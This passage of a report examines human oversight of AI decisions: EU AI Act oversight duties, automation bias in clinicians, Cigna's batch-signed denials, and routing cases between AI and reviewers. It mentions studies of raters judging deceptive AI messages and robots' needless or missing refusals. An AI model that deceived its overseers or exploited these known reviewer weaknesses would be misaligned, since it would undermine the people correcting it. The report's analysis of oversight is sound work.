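Article 26 sets duties for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, such as a benefits office. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 places a duty directly on the overseer, so a caseworker who never corrects anything does not breach them, though the caseworker's employer might.

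Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, because people can know about the tendency and still give in to it. Even experienced radiologists have followed wrong suggestions from an AI. The article also doesn't specify how a provider should create that awareness, so a warning on the screen or a paragraph in a training manual might be enough.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, unless national or EU law makes an exception for police or border authorities. If each reviewer catches 40 percent of wrong matches and they work independently, together they catch 64 percent. If each also rejects 2 percent of correct matches, the pair rejects about 4 percent. The gain will be smaller if both reviewers make the same mistake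 about a convincing photograph.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since 27 July has postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone systems, including those for employment and credit, from 2 December 2027, and to AI inside products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, from 2 August 2028.

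According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Act's rules apply to a stand-alone system already on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. A European benefits office that buys its AI next year might therefore have until August 2030 to meet the oversight rules, although Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to its decisions.

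### Twelve mistaken assumptions

Rules like these depend on assumptions about how people will act when they review a machine's decisions. In September 2025 the EDPS published a list of twelve such assumptions that it considers mistaken, each with a case in which things went wrong. The list is meant as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

| Mistaken assumption | The EDPS's example |
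|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| The system will pass unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions |
| Automation does not influence human judgment | Radiologists became less accurate when an AI gave them wrong suggestions |
| Decisions are not automated if a person supervises | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a tool's reoffending scores |
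| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group could not change the algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020 |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic control |
| Operators have the means to override | Polish employment advisors lacked time, training and guidelines |
| Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations of wrong advice led clinicians to choose worse treatments |
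| Oversight makes up for a system's faults | Many doctors lacked the time and tools to challenge IBM Watson's cancer advice |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret a violence risk score |
| Operators are able to do it | A safety driver was watching television when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Australian staff issued automated welfare debt notices without proper review |

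The legal tests deal fairly well with some kinds of inadequate review. A reviewer who lacks authority or doesn't know how to read the system's output fails all of them. In its recruitment findings, the ICO rejects the idea that a supervisor's presence makes a decision human. The EDPS goes further and wants organisations to presume that a system is deciding by itself when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

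Intentions are harder for the law to deal with. A reviewer can have full authority and excellent training and still use both to give the employer what it wants. In theory, staff in the Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, had the power and understanding to override the notices. But their managers set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without checking them properly. The EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Those who received recommendations were no more inclined to follow a fair AI system than an unfair one, and employees tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

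### Do the rules require evidence?

These laws require that a reviewer be able to catch errors, and the data protection rules also require that the reviewer actually consider the case. None of the laws expressly requires an organisation to show that its reviewers catch errors.

Review by a trained caseworker who reads each file, looks at the relevant evidence and has full authority to reject the AI's answer would very likely count as meaningful human involvement in the EU, the UK and California, even if it made the decisions worse. For example, suppose the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, and the caseworker catches 10 percent of those errors but wrongly overturns 2 percent of the correct outputs. The caseworker then corrects 5 errors and adds 19, which raises the total from 50 to 64.

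The ICO expects the human assessment to have an "actual impact on the outcome", and it criticised employers who could not show how they had kept managers from relying too much on scores. Even if an employer can show that managers often override the scores, those overrides may be wrong. California's rules include an exception to the right to opt out, for hiring and admissions, that depends on whether the technology works for the business's purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate, but there is no equivalent test for the person who reviews its output.

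The AI Act has the same imbalance. Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but nobody has to state the accuracy of the system and its reviewer together, which is what matters to the claimant. Arguably, a system is not "effectively" overseen unless someone has tested the overseers, and a court may eventually agree. For now, the Act's detailed requirements concern what overseers are enabled to do.

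Three reasons support writing the law this way. A court can find out whether a manager opened one candidate's file, but a catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers catch, is measured over hundreds of decisions and can't show what happened in that one. Many decisions have no known correct answer to check the reviewer against. A claimant can also get a proper hearing from an official whose accuracy is mediocre.

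These are good reasons for a test of conduct, but they don't explain why there is no test of results when review is meant to correct errors. In its advice on oversight, the EDPS defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of decisions. An organisation could show that it meets this definition only by measuring whether decisions improve, and Green would require public agencies to produce such evidence before using an algorithm.

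The UK's rule on spot checks shows how far the two approaches can differ. An employer that thoroughly re-examines a tenth of its rejections would learn a good deal about its error rate, and the EDPS includes auditing and sampling among its practical methods. But the ICO would still treat the other nine tenths as automated. An employer that gave every file a brief but genuine review could satisfy the ICO without ever discovering how many mistakes it had missed. Employers can do both, but only the review of every file counts as human involvement.

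Technical standards could fill part of the gap. Companies will be able to use them to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Orrick reports that difficulties with the standards contributed to the delay. A standard for Article 14 could require tests with planted errors, like those in the EDPS's checklist, and set a minimum catch rate and a maximum false-overturn rate. Providers would then have to test their products with the people who will use them, including people who are tired and have more files waiting.

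## Why reviewers miss AI errors

A caseworker can meet every legal test for meaningful involvement and still sign a wrong refusal. The AI's reasons may look convincing, or the caseworker may not think to look for a document that the AI left out. Automation researchers call following incorrect advice an *error of commission* and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it an *error of omission* (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). Automation bias produces both, but reviewers also miss errors for reasons that have little to do with trusting machines, such as a long queue of files or their own prejudices.

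### Following wrong advice

The radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

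| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the scans right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Some of the gap between their accuracy with correct and wrong suggestions reflects the help they got from the correct ones, because the comparison does not include scans read without a suggestion.

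Reviewers probably miss AI errors because checking an output takes more effort than accepting it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, automation bias grows as an output becomes harder to verify independently. A radiologist who has just seen ten correct suggestions also has some reason to trust the eleventh. The effect can occur without an AI. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the experimenters labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) notes that inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate regardless of its label.

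A language model's wrong answer can also come with a fluent justification. In a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into three of the six. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the error-free group scored 84.9 percent for the quality of their reasoning and the other group 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the error-free group and 76.1 percent in the other.

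These averages cover all six patients, including the three for whom both groups got good advice. If the flawed advice did no harm in those three cases, the adjusted drop in the other three was about 28 points. Doctors did not have to use ChatGPT, and about 70 percent of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that a model made by itself. They built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites medical sources, and tested it with 46 doctors in dermatology. Each doctor answered a question alone, saw CORA's answer, judged whether the cited sources supported it, and then gave a final answer. The doctors' overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong,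 the doctor gave up the right answer.

Many of the doctors seem to have checked the sources and been misled by them, rather than deferring blindly. When they thought that none of the sources supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, though, and the influence could run the other way, since a doctor who already finds an answer persuasive may be more inclined to see support for it in a source.

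### When the AI flags nothing

Computer-aided detection, an older technology, marks suspicious areas on a scan for a radiologist to examine. When it misses a cancer, the radiologist sees a scan with no marks or with marks in the wrong places. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites an experiment in which incorrect output made radiologists miss cancers they had caught without help.

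Radiologists have limited attention, so marks draw it toward some areas and away from others. If the marks are usually right, an unmarked area starts to look as if somebody has already checked it. The same work cites a population-scale comparison of screening with and without computer-aided detection. Radiologists scored 0.871 with the technology and 0.919 without it on a measure of how well they told cancers from healthy scans, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. That difference may include false alarms as well as missed cancers.

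Written drafts can have the same effect. In tests, Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals sometimes overlooked documents. A draft that omits a doctor's letter can still look like a complete ruling to the referee who reads it. To notice the omission, the referee has to go back to the file and work out which documents matter, which is much of the work the tool was meant to save. Checking only the statements in the draft is quicker, but it doesn't catch omissions.

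### When errors are rare

Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In an experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage for weapons. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

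People who seldom find anything give up each search sooner. Later experiments by Wolfe's group showed that they also become more reluctant to report what they see, so they miss more and raise fewer false alarms. As an AI improves, its reviewers' catch rate and false-overturn rate would therefore probably both drop. Fewer false overturns are welcome, but the remaining errors become harder to catch because they are rare, even if each one is as obvious as before.

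This also complicates tests of reviewers. Suppose an office measures the catch rate by planting errors in a tenth of its files, when the AI normally makes an error in one file in a hundred. The caseworkers will be more alert during the test than on an ordinary day, so the test will overstate their usual catch rate. The experiments with doctors have the same weakness. The radiologists in Dratsch's study got wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 scans, and the doctors in Pakistan got them for up to half of their cases, so both groups had more chances to become suspicious than they would with a good product.

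### An answer already on the screen

A reviewer who rejects the AI's answer may still be influenced by it. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65, even though participants knew the number had nothing to do with the question. Tversky and Kahneman called this effect *anchoring* and explained that people start from the number they are given and adjust it too little.

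An AI's answer is usually a much better starting point than a number from a wheel of fortune, so people have more reason to stay near it. Suppose an AI calculates that a claimant must repay €4,000 in benefits when the right figure is €1,000. A caseworker who worked it out without the AI might have got close to €1,000. With €4,000 on the screen, the caseworker spots one mistake, reduces the sum to €3,000 and moves on. The office records an override, but the claimant still has to repay three times the correct amount.

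*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found both anchoring and automation bias among people who assessed tissue samples with help from an AI. Those who reported more professional experience relied on the AI less, while those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor sign that they checked the sample independently.

One partial remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but Chanda's doctors all committed to an answer first and still abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted.

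### Advice that suits the reviewer

People tend to examine unwelcome advice more critically than advice they already agree with. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found that police officers were more likely to follow an AI's recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. This makes reviewers least useful where they share the AI's mistakes. A manager who thinks women are worse at a job is unlikely to question a tool that consistently gives women lower ratings.

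The EDPS mentions, in its list of mistaken assumptions, an experiment by the European Commission's research centre that tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". Each applicant spent five minutes adding up small numbers, a task that stood for job performance. Each also decided how much of a 100-point loan to repay after investing it and ending up with 300 points.

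The researchers then used these results to train AI systems that predicted who would do well. A "fair" version for each task used age, education, income and an interview score. A discriminatory version also used gender and nationality, and gave better grades to men and Germans.

In one study, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The human resources professionals earned more if the people they hired had solved more sums, and the bankers earned more if their borrowers had repaid more. Some participants had no AI, while the others saw an AI's grade for each applicant and for each characteristic. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

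| | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals taking part | 460 | 474 | 477 |
| Sums solved by the people they hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums if they had followed the AI | n/a | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Points repaid by the people they lent to | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points if they had followed the AI | n/a | 114.9 | 119.8 |

The professionals did not defer to either the fair AI or the discriminatory one. Even when a system strongly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. They followed both systems equally often.

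The discriminatory AI still changed who got chosen. Without an AI, both male and female professionals favoured women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared. The report is inconsistent about the discriminatory AI's effect. According to its summary, this AI introduced a bias against women, but according to the detailed results, it reduced the existing bias against men. The detailed results do show a reversal among male professionals, who favoured women without an AI and men with the discriminatory one.

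The results for nationality were worse. The discriminatory AI made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI, which ignored nationality, did not remove the German professionals' bias against Italians. The person with the final say can still act on a prejudice even when the AI does not add to it.

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether a fair AI might help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely by giving them a better estimate of everything else. They found no evidence of this. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as with none.

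These professionals rejected nearly half of the AI's strongest recommendations but did not single out the discriminatory ones, so a low rate of agreement with an AI does not prove that reviewers are correcting it. In interviews with 13 of them, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well, which would make it hard for anyone to improve.

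### How review becomes a signature

The doctors in Pakistan had about 12 minutes for each patient. A reviewer at work may have far less time, and good reasons not to use even that. MedPath's entry for the trial lists time pressure, fatigue and financial incentives for efficiency among the factors that can worsen automation bias, although the trial did not test them.

The best-known example is PxDx, a system at the large American health insurer Cigna that ProPublica reported on in March 2023. PxDx compared the treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and flagged mismatches. A company doctor then signed the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

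At that speed, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for the two months. A company that employs only a few doctors for this work therefore limits how carefully they can review claims, whatever its policy requires.

The incentives also favored signing without reading. A doctor who signed a wrong denial would hear about it only if the patient appealed, and according to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to do so. A doctor who stopped to read the files would have fallen behind immediately. The same incentives exist in any office that counts closed files and asks staff to justify overrides but not agreements. Even conscientious staff can learn to sign without checking, because every correction takes time and they hear about almost none of the errors they miss.

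Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool and not AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that nobody was refused care, since the review took place after treatment. PxDx was indeed much simpler than a language model. But the doctors signed without looking at the evidence that could have shown it was wrong, so their signatures would have been no more of a check on a better system.

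Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead. The wording of the insurance plans was important because it said that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. The ruling let the patients continue to argue that signing a batch of an algorithm's denials is not such a decision. At that stage a court assumes that the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what Cigna's doctors had done.

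### Distrust of good advice

A reviewer can also fail by rejecting correct advice. Automation researchers call this *disuse*, and *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause it. A nurse who has answered forty false alarms will be slow to answer the next one. Expertise can also lead to disuse. *Stuck on Suggestions* warns that the experienced people who relied less on the AI may also have underused its accurate advice.

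*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the Commission's experiment, concluded that the professionals suffered from "algorithm aversion", not automation bias. Ignoring the AI cost them money. Those hiring with the discriminatory AI could have found people who solved about five more sums each by following it, but only if they accepted its grades for gender and nationality. Bankers with the fair AI lost nearly eight points per loan by ignoring it, although following it would not have meant accepting such grades.

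In Chanda's figures, doctors missed more than three times as many right answers by distrusting CORA as by trusting it too much. In 171 cases the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right, and the doctors failed to adopt the right answer in 61 of them. In the 48 cases where the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, the doctors gave up the right answer in 17. They handled good and bad advice about equally well, ending up right about 64 percent of the time with each, but they received much more good advice.

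Distrust generally does more damage when the AI is right in most of its disagreements with the reviewer, which will become more common as AI improves. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than doctors without it, but did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone.

Counting errors is not enough when some are much worse than others. If each right answer that Chanda's doctors abandoned had done four times as much harm as each correction they refused, excessive trust would have been the more serious problem. Severity also matters when an action can't be undone. A programmer who wrongly refuses an AI's request to delete old files wastes some disk space, but one who wrongly approves a deletion may lose the only copy of a customer's records.

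### Why warnings and training are not enough

The EU's AI Act asks, roughly, that reviewers be told about automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act makes the system's provider responsible for enabling this awareness, although the bias also has causes in the workplace, which the provider does not control. For example, a warning from the software company will not give Cigna's doctors more time. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer relied too much on an AI often requires knowing the right decision, and for many decisions nobody does.

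The Commission's experiment shows that even a specific warning can have little effect. The professionals with the discriminatory AI knew that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it could make them discriminate. Yet they followed it as often as others followed the fair AI, and rated it no less fair. They also seemed to have little insight into their own behaviour, which would make it hard to correct for the AI's influence. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it.

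Much of the problem also seems to remain after training. All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. The course may have helped, but the trial can't show whether it did because it had no untrained group for comparison.

A course can teach doctors that a model makes mistakes, but not which recommendations are wrong. Doctors who respond by trusting every recommendation less will also reject good advice. In a later trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested case-specific information with 72 doctors who had AI training. All of them saw ChatGPT recommendations, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a rating and a coloured traffic light derived from three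 other language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. It may also overstate how well the light would work in a hospital. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the other three models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the other models may make it too, and the doctor would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

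## Which cases a person should review

A benefits office whose caseworkers can't carefully check every file could ask them to check only some. This might even reduce errors, because a reviewer who sometimes changes correct outputs to wrong ones helps most where the AI is often wrong. *Routing*, which researchers also call deferral, is a rule for which cases the AI settles and which go to a person.

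Routing is meant to achieve *complementarity*, meaning that people and AI together are more accurate than either alone. This requires them to make different errors, since a caseworker who misreads a rule in the same way as the AI can't correct the AI's mistake. It also requires a way to tell whose answer to use when they disagree.

When there are enough opinions on each case, the decision can be made by vote. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written patient cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than either people or models alone, because their different errors cancelled out. An office with one caseworker per file can't hold such a vote, so when the caseworker and the AI disagree, it has to choose between them.

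### Opportunity and risk

Suppose a caseworker and an AI decide the same claims separately. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the share of cases that only the caseworker gets right the *opportunity*, and the share that only the AI gets right the *risk*.

Let *b* be the share of cases in which both are right. Then

AI accuracy = *b* + risk

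person's accuracy = *b* + opportunity

Subtracting the first line from the second shows what happens if the person decides everything:

person's accuracy = AI accuracy + opportunity − risk

A perfect chooser would pick a right answer whenever either of them had one, and would fail only where both were wrong:

perfect chooser's accuracy = *b* + risk + opportunity = AI accuracy + opportunity

The perfect chooser's lead over the better of the two is therefore the smaller of opportunity and risk. A real routing rule is less accurate than the perfect chooser. Its accuracy equals the AI's accuracy, plus the part of the opportunity it sends to the person, minus the part of the risk it sends to the person.

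If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the opportunity is *e* times the catch rate, and the risk is (1 − *e*) times the false-overturn rate. The opportunity therefore cannot exceed the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong in one case in a hundred, review can raise accuracy by at most one percentage point, however good the caseworker or the routing.

### Do teams beat the better partner?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) so that results from different tasks could be compared. Teams of people and AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone.

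The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the team beat both by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the team fell 0.54 short of the AI. Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

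Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, review works best on tasks that people do better than the AI, and becomes less effective as the AI becomes better than its reviewers.

The experiments may have given people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reexamined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants were told whether each answer was correct. On average, teams that received this feedback did slightly better than the better of the person or the AI working alone, while teams without it did slightly worse. The evidence is weak because neither average difference was clearly distinguishable from zero and no experiment varied the feedback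 itself.

Most of the AI in those experiments was also simpler than today's. In October 2026 the original team published a new synthesis in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) that covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the old one. The team used AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, human-AI teams did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure uses only the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so some errors may remain.

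In over 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive but could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 synthesis, teams that divided the work did better than other teams, although this too is a correlation, and those experiments may have differed in other ways. Still, it is a reason to try dividing cases between people and AI.

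### What people know that the AI doesn't

Shi and colleagues measured the possible gain and how much of it they could achieve. They built on a fact-checking study by Rishub Jain and colleagues, and chose tasks that resemble supervising AI. In one, raters decided whether a household robot should carry out or refuse an order. In another, they judged whether an AI's message was deceptive.

The study covered 3,957 questions from 8 datasets. Its 416 raters, recruited online, gave 35,613 judgments, which is three per question in each of three conditions: without help, and with two kinds of AI assistance. The researchers took the most common of the three answers as the human one. They compared it with the answers of two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For raters without help and Sonnet, the results were:

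| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Raters wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Sonnet alone scored 65.3 percent, with an opportunity of 12.7 percent and a risk of 15.5 percent. Letting the raters decide everything would lower the score slightly, to 62.5 percent (65.3 + 12.7 − 15.5), while a perfect chooser would raise it to 78.0 percent (65.3 + 12.7). With Gemini, the opportunity was 13.2 percent and a perfect chooser would reach 76.6 percent.

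The raters and Sonnet shared many errors. If their errors had been unrelated, the raters would have been right on 62.5 percent of the questions Sonnet got wrong, for an opportunity of 21.7 percent. But Sonnet and Gemini shared even more errors. On the questions the researchers held back for testing, a perfect chooser between Sonnet and Gemini would be right 74.9 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 to 79.1 percent for a perfect chooser between the raters and either model. The raters corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was more accurate overall. An office choosing a second source to check its AI should therefore consider how many of the AI's errors that source would correct, as well as its overall accuracy.

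On one group of robot tasks, the raters were better at recognizing danger, while Sonnet made fewer needless refusals. The raters correctly refused 48 unsafe orders that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet correctly refused only two that the raters accepted. When they disagreed about safe orders, Sonnet was right in 15 of 16 cases.

An opportunity of 12.7 percent is not typical of AI outputs, because the researchers looked for tasks on which a model scored below 70 percent. Their most common reason for rejecting a dataset was that models had nearly mastered it.

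### Help that removes the opportunity

Both kinds of assistance in Shi's study made raters agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and answered the ones it was confident about.

| | Without help, against Sonnet | With Sonnet's three answers | Without help, against Gemini | With Gemini's smaller questions |
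|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy of raters | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Catch rate | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| False-overturn rate | about 24% | about 16% | about 22% | about 11% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% | about 7% | 13.2% | about 8% |

Gemini's help made raters more accurate on their own, as the first row shows. But they corrected about a fifth of Gemini's errors instead of more than a third, so they had less to add to what Gemini already got right. With Sonnet's help, even a perfect chooser would reach only about 72 percent, down from 78.

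These comparisons are observational. The researchers collected the three conditions in separate studies and can't show that they assigned raters at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The assistants also had no web search, while the models whose errors the researchers counted could search on two of the datasets. This may help explain why raters with Sonnet's three answers did 26 points worse on one of those datasets, a set of factual questions.

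The drop in the catch rate is large, though, and similar for two different models and methods. It also fits the experiments with radiologists and doctors, who often followed wrong suggestions. Where the AI is weak, an office might get more from a caseworker working alone, if it can tell when to use the caseworker's decision.

### How routing works

Routing normally relies on an estimate of how likely the AI is to be right. An office would set it up in four steps:

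1. Estimate the AI's confidence in each answer. The office can ask the model for a percentage, put the same question to it several times and count how often the answers match, or train another model to predict its errors.
2. Calibrate the estimates on past cases whose right answers are known. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, the answers with 90 percent confidence turn out to be right 90 percent of the time.
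3. Set a threshold, such as 95 percent.
4. Let the AI settle the cases above the threshold and send the rest to people.

Suppose an AI decides 1,000 claims. It makes 16 errors on the 800 claims where its confidence is above the threshold, and 60 on the other 200. A caseworker catches half of the errors in the claims they review and wrongly overturns 5 percent of the correct outputs. Reviewing all 1,000 claims would fix 38 errors and add about 46, raising the total from 76 to about 84. Reviewing only the 200 uncertain claims would fix 30 errors and add 7, reducing the total to 53.

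The difference follows from the break-even formula. This caseworker improves results only where the AI's error rate is above about 9 percent, and the rate is 30 percent among the uncertain claims and 2 percent among the confident ones. However, because no person is involved in the other 800 decisions, the EU and UK rules for solely automated decisions would apply to them.

If all errors count equally, the best possible rule sends a case to the person exactly when the person is more likely than the AI to be right about it (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026, *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*). A threshold on the AI's confidence is a shortcut that leaves out how likely the person is to be right.

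When reviewers can handle only a fixed number of cases, it also matters what they can do with each one. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 answers, 360 of them wrong, with 144 reviews allowed. Ranking the answers by how likely they were to be wrong gave the reviewer about 43 errors that the evidence could directly correct. A ranking that also considered how fixable and how serious each error was likely to be raised this to about 102, although both rankings found nearly the same number of wrong answers.

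The second ranking had its own drawback. In one run, none of the answers that overstated the scope of their evidence reached a reviewer, because they were hard to repair. Weighted by severity, more harm remained than under the simpler ranking. The researchers created the errors themselves and the study had no human participants, so the results are weak evidence about a real office. But an office that ranks files by how quickly staff can fix them would face the same problem.

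### Why calibration is not enough

An AI that is right on 70 percent of claims and always reports 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help decide which claims a person should review because every claim gets the same number. That decision requires *discrimination*, meaning that wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones. The usual calibration methods adjust the confidence values but leave the order of the cases almost unchanged, so they can't provide discrimination.

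In *Knowing What You Know*, Sinha and Pandey (2026), who give Docyt addresses, studied six months of records from a Docyt accounting product in which bookkeepers confirm or correct an AI's labels for financial transactions. They measured how well different scores separated the labels bookkeepers confirmed from those they corrected, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's own confidence scored 0.662, and calibrating it raised this only to 0.672. A separate model, trained to predict whether bookkeepers would confirm the label, scored 0.845.

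They then simulated sending the least certain fifth of transactions to people. When they used the model's own confidence to pick those transactions, 36.3 percent of the labels that bookkeepers had corrected would have gone through unreviewed. Using the separate model reduced this to 29.1 percent.

Even knowing the AI's errors very well doesn't show where a person would do better, because a case that is hard for the AI may be just as hard for the caseworker. Shi and colleagues looked at questions that Sonnet answered inconsistently when asked five times. When the raters and Sonnet disagreed about cultural facts, the raters were right 33 times and Sonnet 17 times. When they disagreed on reasoning puzzles, the raters were right 11 times and Sonnet 17 times.

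One might hope to solve this by asking both for their confidence and trusting whichever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that this can go badly wrong. For yes-or-no decisions, any fixed rule that combines two calibrated confidences will sometimes do worse than the weaker partner, unless it essentially always follows the same one. The following invented set of 100 claims shows how:

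| Claims | Caseworker | AI | More confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Right, 80% confident | Right, 80% confident | Right |
| 15 | Right, 60% confident | Wrong, 80% confident | Wrong |
| 15 | Wrong, 80% confident | Right, 60% confident | Wrong |
| 10 | Wrong, 60% confident | Wrong, 60% confident | Wrong |

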